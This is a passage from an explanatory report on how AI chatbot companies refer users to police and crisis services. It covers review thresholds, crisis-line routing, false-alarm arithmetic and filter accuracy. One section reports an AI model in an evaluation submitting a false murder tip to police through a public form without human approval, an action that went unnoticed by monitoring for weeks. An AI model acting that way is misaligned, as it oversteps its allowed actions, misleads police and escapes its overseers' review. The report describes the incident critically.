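# AI referrals to police and crisis services: harm to the people referred and the capacity of the services

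## Background: how an automated alert becomes a call or a visit

An AI referral starts when software classifies something a person has typed, said or done as a sign of danger, such as a car crash, an attack on someone else or preparations for suicide. The alert becomes a referral when information about the person reaches a third party who may then act, with or without the person's consent. The third party can be a parent, a friend, a doctor, the police, or a counsellor on a crisis line (a telephone, text or chat service for people in acute distress). Many systems only signpost, meaning they show the person a crisis number and let them decide whether to use it.

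Whether a referral policy does more good than harm depends on how a referral affects the person referred, and on how the number of referrals affects the service that receives them and everyone else who needs it at the same time.

There is little direct evidence about what happens after an AI company refers someone to police or a crisis service. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made over 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) says the company gave no breakdown by outcome, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals led to an arrest, a conversation at the door or a visit where nobody was home. Most of the usable evidence concerns people who called a crisis line themselves or whose families called, so it is weaker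 evidence about AI referrals.

### From signal to consequence

The process begins with detection, followed by human review, the choice of a recipient, the dispatch of a responder, the encounter and its aftermath. Some systems skip the review. When a watch calls the emergency number after a crash, no person reviews the alert first, and usually the only check is a countdown during which the wearer can cancel the call.

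Classifiers and other automated tools scan ChatGPT conversations, and trained staff read what the tools flag, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns over time, since a message that looks harmless alone may look different after a week of similar ones. They can dismiss the case, close the account, or escalate it for a fuller investigation that uses structured risk criteria.

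Review makes alerts more accurate but takes time and labour. In *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to review possible suicide cases in under an hour. Though quick for an office, that is slow if a suicide attempt is already under way. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. Some alerts are never sent, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of this failure.

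The next step is choosing whom to notify, which at OpenAI depends mainly on who is in danger. The company tells police about imminent and credible threats to other people, and it may tell a parent or a nominated friend about a risk of suicide. It said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, for privacy reasons.

After a referral, the company has little control over what happens. The police or crisis service that receives it decides whether to send someone, and whoever goes decides what to do there. The visit may end with no action, a conversation, a ride to hospital, an involuntary hold (a short legal detention for psychiatric evaluation) or an arrest. The officer or clinician has probably not read the AI conversation that led to the referral. They act on what they see and what a dispatcher told them, which may be very little.

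### How much the person still decides

Signposting gives a person the contact details of a crisis service and leaves it to them to get in touch. Software can also connect the person by opening a call or chat with the service, but they can still say nothing or hang up.

When a chatbot notifies a trusted contact, the user has chosen that person in advance but does not control when the alert is sent. ChatGPT warns the user that an alert may go out, and the contact receives only the general reason, without the transcript. The contact must first accept an invitation, so the feature works only for people who set it up beforehand. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the setup may be a challenge for someone already in crisis. A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's has less say over who is notified than an adult who picks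 a friend.

A clinician who receives an alert may know the person's history and can use it to judge a worrying sentence. Receiving the alert may also trigger professional duties, whatever the patient would prefer. When a report goes to police, the person doesn't choose the recipient, often gets no warning, and has no say in who turns up.

This ordering may not hold, because people who receive an alert can pass it on. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (Ueda, Heflin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,894 US residents aged 18 to 50 and found that 53.9 per cent said they would call 911, the US emergency number, if a loved one were having a mental health crisis. The question was hypothetical, the sample deliberately over-represented racial minorities, and a text message saying that self-harm came up is a weaker prompt than seeing a loved one in distress.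 Even at half that rate, though, many alerts to friends and parents would lead to emergency calls.

### The services at the receiving end

The main US crisis line is the 988 Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that people have been able to call or text at 988 since July 2022. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the network routes contacts. After the caller picks a service from a menu, the network sends the call to a local centre based on the phone's approximate location. If nobody there answers within about two minutes, the call moves to a national backup centre. The network routes texts by the phone's area code and chats by a zip code the person types in, and both wait about five minutes before they move to another centre. Other crisis lines run alongside 988. NRI's *State Mental Health Agency Support for Crisis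 Contact Centers, 2024* (2025), from a research institute that surveys state agencies, gives a total of 573 centres and more than 7.9 million answered contacts.

Which centre answers matters because local counsellors know the nearby clinics and can often call out a local team, while counsellors at the national backup centres have limited information about either. Between July 2022 and September 2025, local centres answered about 76 per cent of calls, but the national centres answered about 58 per cent of texts and of chats. A person referred to 988 by a chatbot is already typing and may well text or chat rather than call, which would make them more likely to reach a national centre, although the local share of texts had risen to 43 per cent by September 2025.

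The routing also relies on the caller being near the person in trouble. If a company in California rang 988 or 911 about a user in Ohio, the call would ordinarily reach a Californian centre. A company that wants to refer someone therefore has to work out where the person is and find the right local agency itself.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation. If the risk is imminent, they must look for the least invasive way to keep the person safe. They request emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person cannot or will not act to stay safe or when an attempt is already in progress. The request goes to a 911 centre, and a supervisor reviews it afterwards, ideally within 72 hours. When someone contacts the line about another person, as a company would, the crisis centre must try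 to reach the person at risk directly. The 988 Lifeline (2024) defends dispatch without consent by arguing that people usually remain ambivalent about dying until the crisis passes or they die, but it concedes the "questionable efficacy" of a police response.

A 911 centre takes emergency calls of every kind and sends police, fire crews or ambulances. When a call is about somebody who may be suicidal, it often leads to a welfare check, in which patrol officers go to an address to see whether the person is safe. Officers do these checks alongside other work, such as responding to burglaries and traffic accidents. If they decide that the person needs care, they may also provide the transport. Baker and Sorensen (2024), in *The 988 suicide hotline—Lifeline or letdown?*, note that such encounters almost always involve a police vehicle and many times handcuffs. The person is commonly taken to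 a crowded hospital emergency department with few psychiatric staff, where people often wait hours or even days.

Mobile crisis teams are the main alternative to sending a patrol car. A team usually has two members, at least one of them a clinician, who travel to the person. About 2,000 teams saw 890,753 people in 2024, according to NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025). A team may still arrive with police officers or call them once there, as *The Problem With 988* (2024), by the advocacy group Trans Lifeline, points out. Many states also run crisis stabilisation programmes, which offer short stays with specialised staff to people who would otherwise go to an emergency department or jail.

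Canada and the United Kingdom have the same kinds of service but different ways to reach them. Canada opened a national 9-8-8 line for calls and texts in November 2023 and uses 911 for emergencies. The United Kingdom has no single equivalent of 9-8-8. Samaritans, a charity, runs the best-known listening line, the health service offers urgent mental health help through 111, and 999 is the emergency number. Most British patrol officers do not carry guns. In England and Wales, they also generally need a warrant to enter a private home and remove someone for psychiatric assessment. Rules on psychiatric holds vary by state in the United States and by province in Canada.

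### Where crisis contacts end

Few people who contact a crisis line meet a police officer as a result. NRI found that, on average across the states that reported each figure, 61 per cent of contacts needed only support on the line, 4.9 per cent led to a mobile team, 1.4 per cent to police and 1.2 per cent to an ambulance. The mobile teams resolved 64 per cent of their visits on the spot and took 15 per cent of people to an emergency room, and 4.8 per cent of their visits ended in police involvement or an arrest. Different states reported different items, so one cannot simply multiply these percentages together. In one state that NRI followed from end to end, 78 of every 100 contacts ended on the line and 3.5 went on to an emergency room, a hospital ward or similarly intensive care.

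These are mostly people who chose to get in touch. The nearest thing to an AI referral is a call from a worried third party. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) gathers the few studies of such calls. In one of them, emergency services became involved in 58.1 per cent of third-party calls about a person at imminent risk, compared with 43.7 per cent in an earlier study of imminent-risk calls. The gap is a poor guide to what counsellors do, because in the third-party study friends and relatives made the emergency call themselves in about a third of cases, and counsellors made it in only about a quarter. A company also can't wait with the person until help comes, as some of those friends could, so its cases may be more likely to lead to a dispatch. But a chatbot may flag people in far less acute trouble than those whose families call.

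Whether staff send emergency services may depend more on the habits of the individual centre than on who is calling. In a 2007 sample of 42,242 calls to four centres, staff sent emergency services on 2.4 per cent of all calls and 3.4 per cent of third-party calls, but the overall rate ranged from 0.5 per cent at one centre to 8.5 per cent at another.

The Lifeline states publicly, in *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers texters and chatters* (Vibrant is the non-profit that runs the network), that over half of these dispatches have the person's agreement. Drapeau's figures for the local centres that reported from 2020 to 2023 show 16,779 voluntary dispatches and 16,402 involuntary ones, which puts the voluntary share just over half. That share excludes some 5,600 further dispatches in which responders never located the person and the records do not show whether there was consent.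 With those included, the share known to be voluntary falls to 43 per cent. Responders are likely to have trouble finding people after AI referrals too, since a company may hold an email address and a rough location but no street address.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose that 10 people in a group of 1,000 are in real danger. That share, 1 per cent, is the base rate. Software monitors all 1,000 and flags 8 of the 10, so its sensitivity, the share of endangered people it flags, is 80 per cent. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe people but not the other 891, so its specificity, the share of safe people it does not flag, is 90 per cent.

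The software has flagged 107 people, 8 of whom are in danger. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are in danger, is 8 in 107, or about 7 per cent. More than nine in ten of the people flagged are not in danger, even though the software classifies nine people in ten correctly, because the base rate is low. If 100 of the 1,000 were in danger, the same software would flag 80 of them and 90 of the others, and nearly half of its alerts would be right.

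Human review acts as a second test on the shorter list. If the reviewers keep 7 of the 8 real cases and throw out 89 of the 99 false ones, 17 referrals go out and 7 are right. That is a much better ratio than the 8 in 107 before review, but staff have to read all 107 conversations to achieve it. Three of the ten people in danger get no referral, because the software missed two and the reviewers dismissed one.

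Whether an alert is correct depends on what counts as danger. GAO cites estimates that 14.3 million American adults and 2.6 million adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, while just over 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. Serious thoughts are more than 300 times as common as deaths. A system could therefore correctly identify suicidal thoughts in most of the people it flags, even though nearly all of them would have lived through the year without a referral.

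## What chatbot companies now do when a user seems to be in danger or dangerous

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Staff read the flagged material and closed the account but did not tell the police. Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting after the attack, and two days later it explained its decision in writing.

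According to *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026), the reviewers had to decide whether the account broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to police. They found a violation and banned the user, but they did not refer the account because they did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. In the worked example above, human reviewers dismissed one of the eight real cases that the software had caught. In the Tumbler Ridge case, reviewers likewise decided against referring a real case, and they could do so without overlooking any message.

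OpenAI's account doesn't show whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. O'Leary did not describe the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether a careful reader would have foreseen an attack. She also did not say what the police already knew about the perpetrator. If officers had dealt with this person before, a report from OpenAI might have added little, or it might have made them take another look at them.

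The ban did not keep the perpetrator off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it failed to detect the perpetrator's second account, which the company found only after the perpetrator's name became public. Reviewers rely on patterns over time, and a banned user who returns under another name or moves to a competitor's chatbot starts with no history for them to examine. If a company bans someone for alarming messages without making a referral, nobody may then be monitoring that person.

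OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by the time of the letter. Some months earlier it had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, and reviewers could now find an imminent risk even if a user had not discussed a target, a means and a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to police. She also promised direct points of contact for Canadian police, better signposting to local helplines, stronger detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

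The claim about the June 2025 account is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that would have caught the attacker is easy to write once the attacker is known, and O'Leary did not estimate how many harmless users the same rule would catch.

### From a flagged chat to a police referral

In April 2026 OpenAI published the procedure it now follows, in which software flags a chat, staff review it and serious cases go on to a structured risk assessment. The flagging tools include reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. Reviewers have limited access to user data. If they find a violation that warrants a ban, the company aims to immediately close the account and any others the person holds. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the company notifies police if it sees an imminent and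 credible risk of harm to other people.

The wording of this threshold has barely changed since June 2025, when reviewers looked for credible and imminent planning. They now look for credible and imminent risk. The difference could matter a good deal, because a user who rages about his classmates every night and mentions a gun in the house may have planned nothing, but a reviewer could reasonably call him a risk.

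"Imminent" is harder to apply. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban, so the danger in June 2025 may not have been imminent in any ordinary sense. To catch such a case, a company has to refer people who might attack someone within the year, and over that long a period it is harder to tell the users who will act from the many more who won't.

OpenAI lets users appeal a ban but describes no way to contest a police referral, which the user may not hear about until an officer arrives. It tells parents only what they need to know to keep a teenager safe, but it describes no similar limit on what it tells police. It also has no separate rule for someone who threatens both themselves and other people. Since a risk to others is enough to trigger a notification, OpenAI would presumably tell police about such a person, and the officers might arrive expecting an attacker when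 the person is also suicidal.

OpenAI added a milder measure in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and the company may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This spares the user a police visit and may keep the fixation from getting worse, but the user can continue elsewhere, as after a ban.

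All of this depends on reviewers having time to read, and those in the Pulitzer Center story had too little. A bigger team might not have changed the outcome for Tumbler Ridge, where the review did take place. But the looser criteria probably make each case slower to review. A reviewer can quickly check whether a user has named a target and a date, but may have to read weeks of messages to judge a user who has named neither.

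### What the referrals to police have led to

OpenAI made about 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day across all the countries where it operates. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as evidence. Rijo points out that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give a figure for any earlier quarter.

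One case concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accuse him of using ChatGPT during a two-month period to discuss killing his son, who is eight, and attacking officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. These details are secondhand, from a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC.

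If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the replies could show that he was writing a story or that the software had encouraged him. They could also show that it had urged him to get help and he ignored it. Sharing less of a conversation normally protects the user's privacy, but after an arrest the defence may need the missing replies.

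The better documented of OpenAI's two examples is probably not one of the 200 third-quarter referrals it was meant to illustrate. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so he must have entered it around 20 June, and OpenAI presumably sent its information before the quarter began.

The other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which a local television station covered. Cyberstalking can badly frighten a victim and can come before violence, but a cyberstalking case alone is weak evidence that a referral stopped a violent plot. OpenAI picked both cases, so even if both were clear successes, they could not show how often its referrals are right.

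OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, according to Rijo, and the company decides which findings are meaningful enough to share. The most useful number would be the share of referrals in which police found no real danger, but OpenAI can publish that only if police tell it what they found.

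### A tip that nobody at the company decided to send

On the night of 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent false information about a murder to the Philadelphia police, and no employee had reviewed or approved it. Its developer, Anthropic, was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form, which the model filled in and submitted.

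The tip read like a message from a hesitant witness. In the text quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked police to get in touch. The page gave no description of the killer, and the model left the name and contact fields empty, so police could not have replied. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

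The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police centre that vets such information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

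Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) treats the murder tip as one example of Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model also submitted forms to an undisclosed government site instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributes most of the unintended actions to persistence, meaning that the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. That doesn't fit the tip very well, since there was no obstacle in the form, and Anthropic itself says the model was probably just producing example content.

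This case does not count as an AI referral that went wrong, because no user was in danger, no conversation had been flagged, and the model was not responding to a threat. When OpenAI refers someone to the police, an employee has read the material, and the police know which company sent it and can ask for more. An agent (a model that acts on websites by itself) can contact the police through any public form, and the officer who reads the message may think a witness wrote it. An agent that found a real threat could use the same form, without human review or a risk assessment.

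A single false tip in a spam folder takes up very little of a police department's time. If AI agents began sending false tips regularly, departments would have to either spend hours checking them or filter anonymous tips more strictly and miss some genuine ones.

### Alerts to parents and friends

OpenAI handles the risk of suicide differently, responding first inside the chat. ChatGPT shows crisis resources for the user's area and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it directs them to emergency help. OpenAI can also notify another person, but only if the user has a linked parent or a trusted contact.

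Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but they may get an alert by email, text message, push notification or all three when software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Constantin reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has also notified them when it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. The company is working on alerts for paused accounts. This partly closes the gap that the Tumbler Ridge case exposed, because a linked parent now learns of a ban even when the teenager's messages don't meet the threshold for a police referral. When OpenAI bans an adult for violence, it usually tells no one but the user.

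Adults who use ChatGPT can name a trusted contact, an option that OpenAI launched in May 2026. The company told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter who used ChatGPT had never seen a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague then opened a new account and chose to talk to ChatGPT by voice. The app did not mention trusted contacts during setup. When she asked about the feature, ChatGPT first suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and it did not confirm that the feature existed until they pressed further.

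This trial involved only a handful of people, and the exchange is weaker evidence against the feature than it looks because the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode. The bigger problem is that existing users aren't told about it. OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest naming a contact when someone who is typing shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is late to start choosing a friend, opening the settings and waiting for the friend to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

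Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, held focus groups about chatbots earlier in 2026. Participants said it would help to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly, but they were already used to leaning on other people. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone. She told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they burden others, and she doubts that a chatbot can talk them out of that belief or replace a clinician who helps them decide whom to choose. If she is right, the option to choose someone will mostly reach people who already have somebody to turn to.

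### How often chatbots leave out the crisis number

For a user with no linked parent and no trusted contact, the response in the chat may be the only help offered. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, tested such responses with a benchmark called DistressBench. Voss (2026) reports in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* that in about 35 per cent of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correctly identified the user's distress but did not direct the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline. Despite the title, the figure is a share of conversations, not of chatbots.

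Four days earlier, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported new research that also found chatbots were good at detecting a crisis but often failed to refer the user to help. This may well be the same study, so the two reports should not count as separate confirmation.

In these conversations, the models detected the user's distress but did not give a crisis line number, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped. The alert calculations in the previous section miss this problem because they treat detection as the hard part and count each person as either flagged or missed. The failure was worst in conversations of several turns, where the models offered sympathy instead of a practical next step. People probably confide in a chatbot over many messages, so single-message tests may make the models look better than they are.

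Leaving out a crisis line's number is not always a mistake. Someone who has just called 988 gains little from seeing the number again, and a user who gets the same message after every sad remark may stop reading it. Researchers also choose test conversations to be difficult, so the 35 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users go without help. Still, showing a number leaves the user to decide whether to call and passes no information to a third party, so few of the good reasons for hesitating to call the police apply.

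Older and smaller tests also found that chatbots often leave people without help. Moen (2026) gathers several of them in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a review on an app maker's website. In one, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, listed tall bridges for a user who had asked about them after mentioning a job loss. The danger lay in the combination, since either part of the message would be harmless alone. In another study, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis, although a chatbot could fall short of it and still give out a crisis line's number.

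The result closest to plain signposting is from a consumer health chatbot, which showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written scenarios involving suicidal thoughts (29 per cent). With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 55 per cent, and even at 55 per cent the banner would fail to appear in nearly half of the cases it was built for.

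## Estimate how many people would be flagged, and how many wrongly

A company whose software misses too many people in danger can make the software more sensitive, but it will then flag more people who are in no danger. The size of both groups depends on the sensitivity (s), the specificity (c) and the base rate (p). The software rightly flags a share s·p of all users and wrongly flags a share (1 − c)(1 − p), so the positive predictive value (PPV) is

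PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

With the values from the earlier example (s = 0.8, c = 0.9 and p = 0.01), the formula gives the same 7 per cent.

When the danger is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so at least half of the alerts are right only if the false-alarm rate, 1 − c, is about s·p or lower. If one user in 1,000 is in danger and the software catches 90 per cent of such users, most of its alerts will be wrong if it flags more than about one safe user in 1,100. Better sensitivity barely helps, because s can only rise from 0.9 to 1. The false-alarm rate could fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, so most of the improvement has to come from lowering it.

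### One week of suicide alerts

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the company had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the share has stayed the same, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

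Suppose that monitoring software has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. These are illustrative values, not ChatGPT's real error rates. The software would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 9 million, so only 12 per cent of its alerts would be correct. The percentage would be the same for a chatbot with a thousandth of the users.

The base rate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when what it measures is so rare. If its measuring tool wrongly counted one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15 per cent, unless the company corrected for them. The true share would then be 0.05 per cent, and only about 4 per cent of alerts from the same flagging software would be correct.

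The calculation also treats each user as a single test, but software may check every message. If the software wrongly flags one harmless message in 100 and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same few users will keep triggering the software with the same kind of joke or story, so the real chance is lower. Still, software with a specificity of 99 per cent per message can have a much lower specificity per person.

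A company might also want to refer emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people, although this group overlaps with the users who show signs of suicide risk.

### One year of violence alerts

Planned attacks are far rarer. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users and that 100 of them are plotting an attack this year. The software catches 90 of the plotters and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless users over the year, a specificity of 0.99999. It would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, and fewer than 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be plotters. For half of them to be plotters, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11 million harmless users.

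The number of plotters is a guess. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, about 8 per cent of the alerts would be right. The period that the error rate covers matters just as much. Software that wrongly flags one user in 100,000 every week would raise about 520,000 false alarms in a year, with the same 100 plotters to find.

A developer would also struggle to show that its software is this accurate. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, it would have to run about 300,000 harmless conversations through the software without a false alarm. Those conversations would have to resemble what people really type, including murder mysteries.

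### What human review adds and how many reviewers it needs

Suppose staff read everything the software flags, keep 90 per cent of the real cases and dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones. Suppose also that a suicide case takes five minutes to read, a violence case takes 30 minutes, and each reviewer reads for 30 hours a week, 48 weeks a year.

| | Suicide, one week | Violence, one year |
|---|---|---|
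| Real cases among users | 1,350,000 | 100 |
| Real cases flagged | 1,215,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 8,987,000 | 10,000 |
| Share right before review | 12% | 0.9% |
| Real cases left after review | 1,094,000 | 81 |
| False alarms left after review | 449,000 | 500 |
| Share right after review | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewers needed | 28,000 | 4 |

Four reviewers could handle the violence cases, but most of the people they reported would still be harmless. For half of their referrals to be correct, they would have to dismiss more than 99 per cent of the false alarms. Review works much better in the suicide example, but it would take 28,000 reviewers, and the team in the Pulitzer Center story is tiny. The 1.5 million referrals left after one week would equal the number of contacts that all American crisis centres answer in about ten weeks.

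Real reviewers would probably be less accurate than this example assumes. The calculation treats their mistakes as independent of the software's, but they read the same words, so a short story that the software wrongly flagged may mislead them too. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, a reviewer may also start dismissing cases out of habit. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user was desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Judging a reply is a different task from judging the danger a user is in, but this level of agreement gives little reason to expect reviewers to be right 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI says that an alert to a trusted contact may not reflect exactly what the person is experiencing, even though trained staff review every alert.

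### How accurate crisis filters are in tests

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter made by Verily, the life sciences company that funded the study and employs most of its authors. The filter is a large language model with clinical instructions. It first checks whether a message shows a crisis, then classifies the crisis by type, such as suicide, psychosis, abuse or violence towards others.

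The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half of them about a crisis and half about ordinary health matters. Two clinicians labelled them all. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 harmless ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

This was an easy test. About 91 per cent of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and lab results, which are hard to mistake for a suicide threat. The two clinicians agreed on almost every label.

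The team then tested the filter on 794 messages from a dataset that the chip maker Nvidia had assembled on suicide and self-harm. The filter missed 7 of the 397 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent in the previous test.

Nelson and colleagues also tested two general-purpose filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and Nvidia's NeMo guardrail. Since half of the messages in both datasets were about a crisis, they calculated how often an alert would be right if such messages were much rarer:

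| Filter and test messages | 0.5% in crisis | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, simulated messages | 38% | 56% | 72% | 87% |
| Verily, Nvidia messages | 3% | 7% | 12% | 27% |
| OpenAI, simulated messages | 68% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| OpenAI, Nvidia messages | 4% | 8% | 15% | 32% |
| NeMo, simulated messages | 2% | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| NeMo, Nvidia messages | 4% | 7% | 14% | 30% |

Even the lowest of these rates may be too high for a general chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a tenth of the rate in the first column. At that rate, about 6 per cent of the Verily filter's alerts would be correct if its error rates matched those on the simulated messages, and about 0.3 per cent if they matched those on the Nvidia messages. The filter also looks for other kinds of crisis, so its true base rate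 would be somewhat higher. Most of the gap between the two results comes from the researchers' choice of harmless messages, so a filter's advertised specificity is of little use without knowing what those messages were.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that the filter raises too many false alarms to be used without people checking its alerts. All the messages were in English, none came from real chatbot users, and the filter processed each one separately. Crisis signals may be harder to detect in longer conversations. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four chat models on 17 scenarios about people caring for relatives, with conversations of 3 to more than 20 turns. The models detected between 11.8 and 44.8 per cent of the crisis signals. Some signals were explicit, while others were more like an exhausted daughter saying she doesn't know how much longer she can keep going.

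These results are weaker evidence about monitoring software than about chatbots. The test scored the chatbots' replies, so a model might have recognised a crisis and failed to act on it. The test also used few scenarios and models that are now old, and Madad works for a company that makes a caregiving app. If monitoring software caught only 45 per cent of real cases, it would miss about 740,000 of the 1.35 million people in the suicide example each week.

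### Why harmless messages look dangerous

People ask chatbots to help with crime novels, play out video game scenarios and listen to them rant about their lives. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, law professor Diab argues that software can detect violent words in these conversations but can't easily tell when they mean that someone is in real danger.

People can write the same sentence for very different reasons. A novelist and a poisoner may both ask which poison is hardest to trace. A nurse, a student, a bereaved parent and someone planning an overdose may all ask how much of a drug is fatal. Someone who writes that another meeting will make them want to die is probably bored rather than suicidal.

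Harmless users also far outnumber people plotting violence. If one in 200 of a billion users writes violent fiction with a chatbot, that is 5 million people. Software that correctly recognises 999 in every 1,000 of these writers as harmless would still flag 5,000 of them, 50 times the 100 plotters in the violence example.

Ambiguity also causes misses. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, but not about how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated the message as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources, which would have been the right response if a philosophy student had written it. Slang makes messages harder to classify because people write "unalive" both in earnest and as a joke, and a filter may miss new code words for suicide.

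Seeing more of the conversation can settle some of these cases. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time. OpenAI says that in difficult tests that spread the signs across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, and it measured ChatGPT's replies rather than the number of people wrongly flagged.

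Errors in the notes could also lead to people being wrongly flagged. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes. If a note wrongly recorded that a user had once planned an attack, a later request for help writing a thriller might look much more serious than it was.

Even a perfect reading of every chat would leave out most of what professionals use to judge a threat. They look at the person's psychiatric and criminal history, access to weapons and ability to do what they describe. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had only the chats. Diab points out that police had already made several mental health calls to the perpetrator's home and had seized firearms there, and that the firearms' lawful owner then petitioned to get them back. The perpetrator had also been hospitalized involuntarily more than once.

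Diab takes this as a reason not to make companies report threats. It could equally support reporting, because the police had the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's history but not the chats, and might have judged the danger differently with both. Reporting would help only if officers had time to look up each name, and the more harmless people a company reports, the less time officers have for anyone like the perpetrator.

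### Why detecting suicidal words doesn't predict an attempt

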